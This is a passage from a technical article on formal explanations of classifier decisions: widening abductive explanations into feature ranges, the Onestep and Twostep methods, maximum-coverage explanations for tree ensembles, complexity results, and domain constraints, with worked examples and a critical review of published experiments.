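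Now the quiz mark can be widened. The exam and homework add at most 7 points, so the grade stays at B as long as $0.3\,Q + 7 < 9$, or $Q < 6.67$. The quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project mark of 8 is enough for a B by itself. (One example in the paper gives 3.4 as the lower bound, but another correctly gives 0.) The project mark has to stay below 9 to avoid an A, and it has to be at least 7 because the other marks might all be 0. The inflated explanation is therefore a quiz mark from 0 to just under 6.67 and a project mark from 7 to just under 9. It covers two thirds of the quiz marks and a fifth of the project marks, or 13.3% of the feature space.

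How close the procedure gets to these limits depends on the step:

| Step | Quiz | Project | Coverage | Solver checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 8 only | 0% | 7 |
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 8 | 6.0% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 6.6 | 7 to 8.8 | 11.9% | 24 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 6.66 | 7 to 8.98 | 13.2% | 189 |

Izza and colleagues use a step of 0.2. With a step of 2, the first attempt to move the project mark in either direction changes the grade, so the mark stays at 8 and the explanation still has zero volume. Very small steps get close to the true limits but need many checks. Binary search needs fewer. If a bound of 6.6 is safe, every smaller one is too, so each check halves the interval that contains the limit. Finding the quiz limit to within 0.02 takes about eight checks instead of 84.

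### Tree models and an early test

Decision trees and forests need no step size. A tree only compares a feature with fixed thresholds, so it treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. If the trees in a forest compare age with 30, 45 and 60, the model distinguishes only four intervals: under 30, from 30 to under 45, from 45 to under 60, and 60 or over. The procedure can treat these as four categories and add them one at a time, so the bounds it finds are exact.

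Izza and colleagues tested this in 2023 on random forests of 100 trees each, trained on 38 public datasets with 4 to 64 features. Producing an inflated explanation on a laptop took 7.11 seconds on average. The average was below half a second for half of the datasets, but 144.48 seconds for the slowest, wpbc, which accounts for more than half of the overall mean. Explanations for wpbc fixed about 20 features on average, and finding the AXps took less than a second, so nearly all the time went into widening.

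The procedure widened nothing on three datasets. Their entries in the public repository OpenML, *mofn-3-7-10* (2017), *threeOf9* (2017) and *xd6* (2017), list only features with two values. As shown above, a two-valued feature in an AXp can never be widened, so these results do not point to a weakness in the procedure.

In the version of the paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, Izza and colleagues left these datasets out and added a comparison of coverage before and after widening. The average ratio ranged from about 5 on a dataset about reoffending to $5 \times 10^{38}$ on one about textures. The texture explanations contain about 23 features, so if each feature can take 50 times as many intervals as before, coverage grows by a factor of $50^{23}$, which is more than $10^{38}$. The widened explanation may still cover very little of the space. If each feature has 100 intervals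 and the explanation allows 50 of them, it covers $0.5^{23}$ of the space, or about a ten-millionth.

Neural networks have no thresholds to provide ready-made intervals, so Labbaf and colleagues widened the explanations for their heart-attack network by trial, using a neural network verifier and a strict limit on the number of attempts. This took about 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds per explanation, more than six times as long as computing the AXp alone. The share of features not fixed to a single value rose from 38% to 79%. On average, two or three of the 13 features remained fixed to one exact value, so the volume can still be zero.

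### One optimisation per bound

Rocha Filho and colleagues avoid steps altogether. Their method Onestep has a solver find the nearest value at which the class can change. For the upper bound of feature $i$, it computes

$$t^* = \min\,\{\,x_i :\ x \in B,\ x_i \ge v_i,\ \kappa(x) \ne c\,\}.$$

Here $B$ contains the inputs that the explanation would cover if feature $i$ were free. The features already widened stay within their new ranges, the rest of the AXp keeps the instance's values, and all other features can take any value. No value between $v_i$ and $t^*$ allows a different class, so the new upper bound is $t^*$ minus a small $\varepsilon$. If the problem has no solution, the upper bound moves to the top of the feature's domain. A similar maximisation gives the lower bound.

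In the grading example, a single minimisation would return 6.67 for the quiz, whereas the stepwise search needed dozens of checks to get close. For a linear classifier, each optimisation problem is a linear program. For a neural network, it is a mixed-integer program of the kind already used to compute the AXp, except that the solver must find the best solution instead of any solution.

Finding each bound exactly does not make the whole explanation as broad as possible, because the range of one feature can limit the next.

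### The first feature takes all the room

In the grading example, widening the project mark first would have led to the same two ranges. Usually the order in which features are widened matters, and Izza and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that it can be very important.

Suppose a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 answers "positive" if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and the instance is (0.8, 0.8). Neither value guarantees this answer alone, so the AXp contains both features. Onestep widens $x_1$ first. With $x_2$ fixed at 0.8, $x_1$ can range from 0.2 to 1. Because $x_1$ can now be as low as 0.2, $x_2$ must be at least 0.8, so its range is 0.8 to 1. The box covers 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the space. Widening $x_2$ first swaps the two ranges and gives the same coverage.

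A better box lets both features run from 0.5 to 1 and covers 0.25, the most any box can cover here. A box that starts at $a$ for $x_1$ has to start at $1-a$ or higher for $x_2$, so it covers at most $(1-a) \times a$, which is largest at $a = 0.5$. Both boxes are inflated explanations by the definition above, because neither can grow in any single direction without losing the guarantee. The definition only rules out explanations that can be improved by changing one feature alone, and getting from the first box to the second requires narrowing the range of $x_1$.

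Every linear classifier has this problem. When the AXp's features are fixed and all other features take their least favourable values, the score is still on the right side of the threshold, and its distance from the threshold is the slack. Widening a feature in the direction that moves the score towards the threshold uses up slack. The first feature cannot reach the end of its domain in that direction, because it would then have been redundant, so it widens until it has used all the slack except the tiny amount that $\varepsilon$ leaves over. Every later feature can then widen only in the direction that moves the score away from the threshold.

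In one of Rocha Filho and colleagues' explanations, for example, Onestep let a wine sample's total phenols rise from 0.98 to 1.95, but the other three features could not rise. Two of them still had some room below the sample's value. The third, flavanoids, was already at the lowest value in its domain, so the explanation requires it to lie between 0.34 and 0.34.

### Holding back before widening fully

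Rocha Filho and colleagues' second method, Twostep, prevents the first feature from using all the room for widening. In a first pass, it computes each range as Onestep does but moves the bounds only a fraction $p$ of the way from the instance's value to the ends of that range. In a second pass, it goes through the features again and widens each range as far as possible. With $p = 1$, Twostep is the same as Onestep.

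In the example with the instance (0.8, 0.8) and $p = 0.5$, Twostep works as follows:

| Pass | Feature | Other feature's range | Widest safe range | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0.8 only | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 1 | $x_2$ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.9 |
| 2 | $x_1$ | 0.65 to 0.9 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 0.35 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

The final box covers 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, which is 42% more than Onestep's 0.16 but still less than 0.25. No other value of $p$ gives higher coverage in this example. With $p = 0.25$ or $p = 0.75$, the box covers about 0.215. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, coverage falls back to 0.16 because $x_1$ gets nearly all the slack, in the second pass when $p$ is near 0 and in the first when $p$ is near 1.

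The same calculation works for any linear classifier. In the first pass, the first feature gets a share $p$ of the slack, the second gets a share $p$ of what is left, and so on. In the second pass, the first feature gets the remainder. If the AXp has $k$ features, the first gets $p + (1-p)^k$ of the slack in total, and each later feature $i$ gets $p(1-p)^{i-1}$. For ten features and $p = 0.5$, the first gets just over half and the tenth about 0.1%. A smaller $p$ spreads the slack more evenly. With $p = 0.25$, the first feature gets 31% and the tenth about 2%. The order still matters in Twostep, but less than in Onestep.

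Rocha Filho and colleagues show the effect on an iris that a linear classifier labels setosa. Its sepal width is 3.4 cm, its petal length is 1.4 cm and its petal width is 0.3 cm. The sepal length is irrelevant.

| Feature | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered | 8 | 13 |

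In Onestep, widening the range for sepal width used up the slack, so neither petal measurement could rise above the instance's value. With Twostep, the range for sepal width is about a sixth narrower, but the box has more than twice the volume.

### How much Twostep gains on real data

In 2026, Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets. They used a quarter of each dataset to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by the sign of a weighted sum, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They explained the predictions for the remaining rows and counted how many rows of the dataset each explanation covered. The table gives the averages for Onestep and for Twostep with $p = 0.25$. Every explanation covers its own instance, so an average of 1 means that none covered any other row.

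| Dataset | Features | SVM: Onestep | SVM: Twostep | Network: Onestep | Network: Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 30.41 | 35.04 | 19.57 | 21.81 |
| Blood donation | 4 | 519.92 | 520.85 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 36.03 | 49.60 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| User knowledge | 5 | 38.29 | 37.81 | 12.85 | 13.91 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 27.51 | 27.89 | 12.94 | 14.34 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 12.07 | 15.52 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
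| Glass | 9 | 24.66 | 26.19 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Climate model crashes | 18 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The paper's abstract says that Twostep increases coverage "by up to 72.60% on average across datasets". This figure is the largest gain for any dataset, not the average over all of them. It comes from the neural network on the glass dataset, where average coverage rose from 1.46 to 2.52 rows out of 214. The mean of the 12 percentage gains at $p = 0.25$ is about 8% for the SVMs and 14% for the networks. In absolute terms, the benefit is clearer on the banknote data, where the SVM's explanations cover about 14 more rows each on average.

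On the datasets with 13 or more features, explanations from either method cover almost nothing beyond the instance itself. Average coverage exceeds 1.25 only for the SVM on the Parkinson's data. Twostep can do little about this, because a row has to satisfy every condition, and the more features the AXp contains, the less room there is to widen the values of each. Rocha Filho and colleagues name the loss of coverage in high dimensions as a clear limitation of both methods. The datasets are also small, with 150 to 1,372 rows.

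In the test with shifted copies of the instance, Twostep did better than Onestep more often than it did worse, on every dataset and with both kinds of classifier. For the network on the breast cancer data, it covered more copies than Onestep in 136 cases, although it had covered more real rows in only two. But no feature in these copies differed from the instance by more than a thousandth of its range. Twostep's explanations are therefore less likely to require exact values, but the result does not show that they would apply to other patients.

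Twostep also lowers coverage in some cases, which the averages don't show. With $p = 0.25$, one Twostep explanation of the banknote SVM covered 51 times as many rows as its Onestep counterpart, while another covered 66% fewer. For the SVM on the user knowledge data, where the class is the student's knowledge, Twostep covered fewer rows in 89 cases, more in 60 and the same number in 154. For the network on the glass data, it covered more rows in 66 cases and fewer in two. Coverage can fall because Twostep narrows one feature's range to widen others, and the rows may lie in the part it removes. Since both explanations come with a proof, a user could compute both and keep the one that covers more rows.

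The mean width of the ranges hardly reflects any of this. For the SVM on the iris data, coverage rose by 15% at $p = 0.25$ while the reported width fell by about 1%. Rocha Filho and colleagues scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and define the measure as a mean, so it cannot exceed 1. The reported widths go as high as 17.5, so they are probably sums.

Twostep solves twice as many optimisation problems as Onestep, but the extra time was modest for the SVMs. Each SVM explanation took at most 0.15 seconds, an increase of no more than about 56%. For the networks, Twostep increased the time by between 14% and 156%. The largest increase was on the ionosphere data at $p = 0.75$, from 1.94 to 4.95 seconds, with no improvement in coverage. On the glass data, covering an extra 1.06 rows took about 0.2 seconds longer.

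Rocha Filho and colleagues did not run the 2023 stepwise method. They used Onestep in its place because Onestep is faster and cannot overshoot a bound. This is a reasonable argument about a single range, but it does not settle which method covers more, because a coarse step can leave room for later features. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.7$, and the instance is again (0.8, 0.8). Onestep widens $x_1$ to the range from 0.45 to 1, which leaves 0.8 to 1 for $x_2$ and a coverage of 0.11. With a step of 0.2, the stepwise method has to stop at 0.6 for $x_1$, so $x_2$ can also go down to 0.6, and the coverage is 0.16. The experiment therefore shows how Twostep compares with Onestep, but any coverage advantage over the stepwise method remains an inference.

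Onestep and Twostep also keep the features of the AXp they start from, though another AXp of the same instance might widen much further. Izza and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that stronger guarantees of optimality would make the problem harder. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza and colleagues addressed this harder problem for forests and boosted trees by searching for the broadest region across all AXps at once.

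## How can the explanation that covers the most be found?

Greedily widening a single AXp does not show how much larger a region another AXp or another widening order would have produced. Izza and colleagues define the *maximum inflated explanation* as the inflated explanation with the largest coverage across all AXps of the instance. Their 2025 algorithm searches for it in random forests and boosted trees by starting with the whole feature space and shrinking it only as far as counterexamples require.

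### A finite choice of regions

The search is possible because a tree model's prediction can change only when a feature's value crosses one of the model's thresholds, or split points. In one of the paper's examples, a forest of three trees compares the petal width of an iris, which runs from 0 to 3, with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. A flower with a petal width of 0.2 lies in the first of the four intervals, so the search only has to consider four ranges for the explanation: widths up to 0.75, up to 1.55, up to 1.65, or all widths.

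In general, if a feature has $n$ intervals and the instance lies in the $e$-th, a range can start at any of $e$ places and end at any of $n-e+1$. The number of possible regions is the product of the number of ranges for each feature. With 11 intervals per feature and the instance always in the middle one, each feature has 36 possible ranges, so 13 features give about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ possible regions. That is too many to check one by one, so a solver has to search them.

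Solvers of the kind needed here maximise weighted sums, so Izza and colleagues take the logarithm of the coverage:

$$\log \mathrm{prop}(E) = \sum_i \log \frac{|E_i|}{|D_i|}.$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the region with the largest sum also has the largest coverage. Each range can therefore have a fixed weight, computed in advance. Petal widths up to 0.75 make up a quarter of the domain, so their weight is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$. A feature left free has weight $\log 1 = 0$, and any restriction lowers the sum.

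### Propose, check, exclude

The algorithm alternates between two solvers. The first finds the region with the largest coverage among those not yet excluded. The second uses a logical description of the trees to search that region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the algorithm adds a clause that excludes every region containing this counterexample, and the first solver runs again. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the region. This is the hitting-set method for finding smallest explanations, with ranges instead of fixed values.

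Three rounds are enough for the earlier classifier, which outputs "positive" if $x_1 \ge 0.9$, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 0.1. The instance is again (0.95, 0.5), which lies in the top interval of both features, so only the lower bounds can vary. The lower bound can be 0, 0.1 or 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0 or 0.1 for $x_2$, which gives six regions.

| Round | Largest region left | Coverage | Counterexample | New clause |
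|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | $x_1 \ge 0.1$ |
| 2 | $x_1 \ge 0.1$ | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.05) | $x_1 \ge 0.9$ or $x_2 \ge 0.1$ |
| 3 | $x_1 \ge 0.1$ and $x_2 \ge 0.1$ | 0.81 | none | |

The first counterexample differs from the instance on both features, which would give the clause "$x_1 \ge 0.1$ or $x_2 \ge 0.1$". The answer stays negative if $x_2$ returns to 0.5, so the low value of $x_1$ is enough to change the class. The algorithm can shorten the clause to "$x_1 \ge 0.1$", which excludes more regions. Izza and colleagues suggest collecting all such single-feature changes before the first round, which would save one of the three rounds here.

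The second counterexample allows no such shortcut, because (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05) are both positive. Raising either lower bound would exclude it from the region. The solver proposes raising the bound for $x_2$ to 0.1, which leaves a coverage of 0.81, because raising the bound for $x_1$ to 0.9 would leave only 0.1.

The first region that passes is also the largest sufficient region. Each clause excludes only regions that contain a known counterexample, and a sufficient region contains none, so every sufficient region is still available in every round. The proposed region is at least as large as any other available region, so when it passes, no sufficient region can be larger. This holds for any measure of coverage, as long as the first solver maximises it.

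Every proposal before the final one is invalid, so if the algorithm runs out of time, it has no explanation to return, whereas inflation has one from the start. The coverage of the algorithm's latest proposal is still an upper limit on how much any valid explanation can cover. If an inflated explanation covers 15% and the search stops at a proposal covering 18%, the best explanation covers at most three percentage points more than the inflated one.

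### Three encodings

Izza and colleagues compared three ways to write the proposing step. All three use one yes-or-no variable for each possible range of a feature, because the logarithm of a range's width cannot be split into separate terms for the lower and upper bounds. A feature with 100 thresholds may need up to 2,601 of these variables.

The naive encoding has variables for little besides whole ranges, which makes counterexamples awkward to exclude. For example, a counterexample might differ from the iris with a petal width of 0.2 only in having a width of 0.8. To exclude it, the naive encoding has to rule out each of the three ranges that extend past 0.75. The bounds-based encoding adds variables for the ends of the ranges, so it needs only one condition, that the upper bound is no higher than 0.75. The difference becomes large with hundreds of thresholds and many counterexamples.

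The third encoding rewrites the bounds-based one as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Its variables are 0 or 1, and "if A then B" becomes $A \le B$. This lets Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, replace the MaxSAT solver RC2 in the proposing step.

Changing the solver made the biggest difference. On 300 forest predictions with a limit of 900 seconds each, the naive encoding timed out on 68, the bounds-based encoding on 34, and the version with Gurobi on none. On the wine data, RC2 failed on 22 of 25 instances with the naive encoding and on 20 with the bounds-based one. Izza and colleagues suggest that MILP solvers suit the proposing step because they can use linear relaxations and cutting planes, while RC2 is built for inherently Boolean problems.

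The mean times for RC2 are misleading. On the wine data, the naive encoding has a mean of 88 seconds, although 22 of its 25 runs hit the 900-second limit. The mean must leave those runs out, which makes the naive encoding look faster than the bounds-based encoding, whose mean is 367 seconds, even though the naive encoding is slower.

### How much coverage the search gains

Izza and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer, using 25 random instances from each of 12 datasets with only numeric features. For each instance, they compared the maximum inflated explanation with an ordinary one, made by greedily widening a single AXp. The table gives average coverage, which is the share of the feature space an explanation covers, and average size, which is the number of features it uses. The paper reports sizes for the forests but not for the boosted trees.

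| Dataset | Features | Forest size: ordinary | Forest size: maximum | Forest coverage: ordinary | Forest coverage: maximum | Boosted coverage: ordinary | Boosted coverage: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.59% | 8.94% | 1.34% | 17.77% |
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.30% | 18.44% | 6.59% | 24.26% |
| banknote | 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 11.84% | 24.11% | 18.21% | 21.33% |
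| breast-cancer | 9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 15.39% | 23.27% | 0.38% | 2.21% |
| bupa | 6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.39% | 4.20% | 0.49% | 2.78% |
| car | 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 52.42% | 53.61% | 26.54% | 26.91% |
| ecoli | 7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.19% | 7.15% | 2.92% | 5.29% |
| haberman | 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.54% | 8.70% | 1.40% | 2.71% |
| iris | 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.65% | 9.85% | 20.63% | 22.29% |
| lupus | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 19.93% | 26.58% | 16.56% | 19.47% |
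| new-thyroid | 5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 9.98% | 12.62% | 4.63% | 7.39% |
| wine | 13 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 1.51% | 3.49% | 6.18% | 14.02% |

(The paper's own results table lists new-thyroid with three features, which cannot be right if explanations average more than three. Another table in the extended version gives five.)

The gain depends heavily on the dataset. For forests, average coverage rose more than tenfold on the bupa data, more than threefold on appendicitis, and about twofold on banknote. The largest gain for boosted trees was on ann-thyroid, from 1.34% to 17.77%. On the car data, coverage rose almost not at all with either model because greedy widening had already come close to the best possible result, which only a method that finds the optimum could have shown.

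Even the broadest provable box around an instance often covers little of the space. For forests on the bupa data, it covers 4.2% on average. According to the paper's text, the maximum coverage for boosted trees is between 12% and 53% on eight of the 12 datasets, but its table shows seven datasets above 12% and a highest value of 27%.

The gains are also very uneven, which the averages hide. For one boosted-tree prediction on the bupa data, the maximum explanation covered about 98,000 times as much as the ordinary one. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the ordinary explanation must have covered less than about 0.001%. The paper's "average" ratios do not reflect such cases. For forests on the bupa data, the ratio is given as 10.7, although one of the 25 individual ratios was 3,128, which alone would put their mean above 125. The reported figure is roughly one average coverage divided by the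 other, so it mostly reflects instances whose explanations were already broad.

Maximising coverage takes longer. For forests, an ordinary inflated explanation took about a quarter of a second on average, while a maximum one took 33 seconds with Gurobi. The averages for individual datasets ranged from 0.14 seconds (car) to 196 seconds (wine). Boosted trees averaged about 12 seconds. Part of the spread comes from the number of rounds, which averaged two per forest explanation on car and 141 on wine. But banknote needed only eight rounds and still took 21 seconds. It has just four features, so the forest's comparisons probably divide each one into a great many possible ranges.

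### Does more coverage cost more conditions?

On nine of the 12 datasets, the average size of the forest explanations changed by at most 0.1 features, even where coverage multiplied. On the other three, explanations became longer for lupus and shorter for appendicitis and wine. Sizes did not go up together with coverage, as they should have if broad explanations generally had to be long.

This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because the ordinary explanations were not the shortest ones. Each started from whichever AXp the deletion algorithm found, so size and coverage could both improve at once. A proper test would take the smallest explanation of each instance, widen it as far as possible, and compare it with the broadest explanation. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoding that could supply the smallest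 explanations for random forests and boosted trees, though it measures size by the number of features and does not maximise coverage.

The wine result, the most striking in the size column, is especially doubtful. Ordinary explanations for wine mentioned 11.2 of 13 features on average. In the extended version, Izza and colleagues also computed AXps for forests whose trees cast weighted votes, and on wine these averaged 4.4 features. The two kinds of forest are different models, but on the six other datasets in both experiments, the average sizes differ by at most 1.1 features. The forest behind the 11.2 may have been unusual, the deletion order may have been unlucky, or the number may be a mistake. In any of these cases, the fall to 4.3 would be due more to the high starting figure than to the search for broad explanations.

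The lupus result is the opposite case, with explanations growing by about ten features in total across 25 instances. Some of these decisions evidently have a broad explanation that needs an extra condition, but it is unclear from the averages how many.

### The definition and the algorithm can disagree

Explanations can also become longer because the algorithm never tests whether the features it restricts form an AXp. They must, because a maximum inflated explanation is by definition an inflated explanation. The pseudocode collects the features whose ranges are narrower than their domains and checks only that the region is sufficient. Izza and colleagues conclude that a region that passes this check also meets the definition, but this does not always follow.

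In the three-round example, $\{x_1\}$ is the only AXp, so the definition allows only the strip that covers 0.1, but the algorithm returns the box that covers 0.81.

The reasoning fails in the second round. Izza and colleagues describe converting each counterexample into a contrastive explanation (CXp) of the instance, then excluding that CXp. The only CXp here is $\{x_1\}$, which the first clause already excludes. Reaching the counterexample (0.5, 0.05) requires changing both features, so it does not correspond to any CXp. The algorithm can continue only if it excludes the counterexample itself.

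The algorithm's answer is the better choice for coverage. The algorithm searches all sufficient boxes around the instance, and the inflated explanations are only some of these, so its result is never smaller than the one the definition specifies. The box also has no redundant condition, since dropping $x_2 \ge 0.1$ would let in counterexamples. However, the user can no longer be sure that every feature in the explanation matters for this instance.

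Enforcing the definition would take more work. The 2026 paper proves that recognising an AXp of a tree ensemble is complete for the class $\mathrm{D}^P$, because it combines whether the features are sufficient (a coNP question) with whether each of them is needed (an NP question). The algorithm's final check tests only sufficiency. Testing whether each feature is needed would take one more solver call per feature, and the search would have to exclude any region that failed and continue. In the example, it would eventually end at 0.1.

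The experiments do not separate the two kinds of region, so some of the measured gain may come from boxes like the one above, which greedy widening from an AXp cannot reach.

### How hard is the problem?

In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals per feature. Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid such growth altogether.

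Even checking whether given conditions are sufficient, which each round requires, is hard for random forests. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that this check is coNP-complete. For a single tree, it takes only polynomial time.

They also placed the search for a smallest explanation of a forest's decision at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, point out a gap in that proof and give a new proof that avoids it. The problem stays intractable even if every tree in the ensemble has a small constant size. These proofs use two-valued features, for which the smallest explanation also has the largest coverage, so finding the explanation with the largest coverage is at least as hard. Allowing more values cannot make the general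 problem easier, because it still includes the two-valued case.

A second reason to expect difficulty comes from the geometry of the proposing step. After a few rounds, the first solver has to find the largest box that contains the instance and none of the counterexamples found so far. Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011), in *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*, study this task when the box must contain one corner of a unit cube. With $n$ points to avoid in $d$ dimensions, known methods take time $n^{O(d)}$. They show that, under standard assumptions, the exponent has to grow with $d$.

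Approximating the largest box is also hard. Unless a widely held assumption is false, any algorithm that guarantees a box within a factor of $2^n$ of the largest has a running time in which the exponent of $n$ depends on the dimension. Approximation is easier if the box may lie anywhere. For that problem, *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) gives an approximation algorithm whose running time increases by only about a factor of $\log n$ with each added dimension.

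A box that doesn't have to contain a particular point can always cover at least $1/(n+1)$ of the cube's volume, because cutting the cube into $n+1$ equal slabs leaves at least one slab with no point inside it. A box that has to contain a particular point has no such minimum, because a counterexample may lie right next to that point. An explanation has to contain its instance, so it belongs to the harder case.

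Similar results hold when coverage means a number of rows. The task is then close to the maximum box problem, which *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* defines as finding the box with the most positive points and no negative ones. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which uses such boxes to describe groups of sepsis patients, reports that the problem is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions (here, features). However, *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016) gives evidence that, for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, about $n^d$ is the best possible running time for a version in which points carry positive or negative weights. For 100 points, this is $10^8$ steps with four features and $10^{26}$ with 13.

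These are all worst-case results. On the wine forest, which has 13 features, the search still finished for all 25 instances, taking 141 rounds on average. Real forests seem to be far from the worst case at this size, but there is no theoretical reason to expect the same at 50 or 100 features.

### Other measures, other models and larger forests

Izza and colleagues measured coverage only as a share of the feature space. Their version based on training data also turns into a sum of logarithms, but if no training row falls into the instance's own interval for some feature, the share can be zero, which has no logarithm.

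The number of rows that satisfy all the conditions does not split into one term per feature, so taking the logarithm does not help. But the proof of optimality works for any measure that the first solver can maximise, and a mixed-integer formulation of the maximum box problem already exists, according to the 2014 sepsis study. In principle, the first solver could maximise the number of rows covered while the second still checks the whole region. This would give the provable box that covers the most recorded cases.

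Extending the method beyond trees is harder because linear classifiers and neural networks have no finite list of ranges to choose from. Onestep and Twostep, the methods of Rocha Filho and colleagues, work on such models but do not look for the largest region. One could place an artificial grid over each feature and run the same search to find the largest box on that grid. A finer grid would bring the result closer to the true maximum but would require more variables and probably more rounds.

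Scale is the most pressing limit for tree models. The search for maximum explanations covered datasets with at most 21 features, while the extended version reports ordinary AXps for datasets with up to 64. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that SAT and MaxSAT methods for tree ensembles often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous, even for ordinary AXps, which are easier to find than maximum explanations. They propose rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure, as an alternative.

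A weaker notion of "most general" avoids the choice of a measure. A software notebook published in 2026 by CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, computes "coverage reasons" for random forests, which are explanations for which no other explanation covers all the same inputs and more. In its example, each of the conditions $A_1 > 20$, $A_1 > 30$ and $A_2 = 1$ is enough for the decision. The second is discarded because every input above 30 is also above 20. The first and third both remain because each covers inputs that the other doesn't, and choosing between them would again require a measure. The software can discard the second condition only because it is given the rule that $A_1 > 30$ implies $A_1 > 20$, which means that no input can answer yes to the forest's question $A_1 > 30$ and no to $A_1 > 20$.

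## What changes when some combinations of values cannot occur?

The rule that $A_1 > 30$ implies $A_1 > 20$ is a *domain constraint*, a rule about which combinations of feature values can occur. Such rules are common. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) mention biological facts, such as that every pregnant patient is a woman, and university course prerequisites. Other constraints come from how a dataset stores its features. If it records the month as 12 yes-or-no features, one for each month, only 12 of the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations can occur.

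Call an input *feasible* if it satisfies all the domain constraints, and write $C(x)$ for "$x$ is feasible". A set $X$ of features is now sufficient if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

The condition $C(x)$ is the only change from the original definition. An input that cannot occur no longer counts as a counterexample, even if it agrees with the instance on $X$ and gets a different class. The solver takes the constraints as extra premises, and the deletion algorithm works as before.

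### How constraints shorten explanations

In one of Gorji and Rubin's examples, a company uses a classifier to shortlist graduates based on which of four courses they took. It shortlists those who took Knowledge Representation together with Logic or Probability, and those who took Probability and AI but not Logic. The university requires every student to take Probability or Logic. AI requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires AI or Logic, so only nine of the 16 combinations of courses can occur.

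If every combination of courses were possible, the only AXp for a graduate who took just Logic and Knowledge Representation would contain both courses. Knowledge Representation would not be enough, because the classifier rejects someone who took only that course. But the university's rules don't allow anyone to take only that course. Anyone who took Knowledge Representation also took either Logic or AI, and anyone who took AI also took Probability, so having taken Knowledge Representation is now enough to guarantee a place on the shortlist. The explanation is shorter and more general, since it covers four of the nine feasible inputs instead of three.

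For a graduate who took only Probability and AI, the AXp shrinks from "Probability, AI and no Logic" to "AI and no Logic". This time the coverage stays the same, because the rules imply that everyone who took AI also took Probability.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every AXp computed without constraints contains an AXp that accounts for them. If a set of features has no counterexample among all inputs, it has none among the feasible ones, so it remains sufficient, though some of its features may no longer be needed. The smallest explanation therefore never gets longer, and it can get much shorter. For example, if the first of $n$ features can be 1 only when all the others are 1 too, an explanation that listed all $n$ features as 1 shrinks to the first feature alone. Gorji and Rubin also found shorter explanations for classifiers learned from real data.

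When Gorji and Rubin explain an acceptance, they count impossible inputs as accepted. This lets existing programs compute the explanation without changes to their algorithms, and for the graduate with Logic and Knowledge Representation it gives an AXp with one condition. If impossible inputs were counted as rejected instead, each would become a possible counterexample to the explanation. The graduate's AXp would then grow to three conditions, "Logic, Knowledge Representation and no AI", because a student with AI but without Probability would count as a rejection.

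Often nobody has written the constraints down. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes how to extract them from a dataset with a MaxSAT solver, as if-then rules that predict one feature from others. In one example, a relationship value of "husband" or "wife" determines a person's marital status, so an explanation that mentions the relationship can leave out the status. A dataset may contain many such rules, so the method stops at a limit, for instance on running time, the number of rules, or how many rows must support each rule.

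### When the shorter explanation covers less

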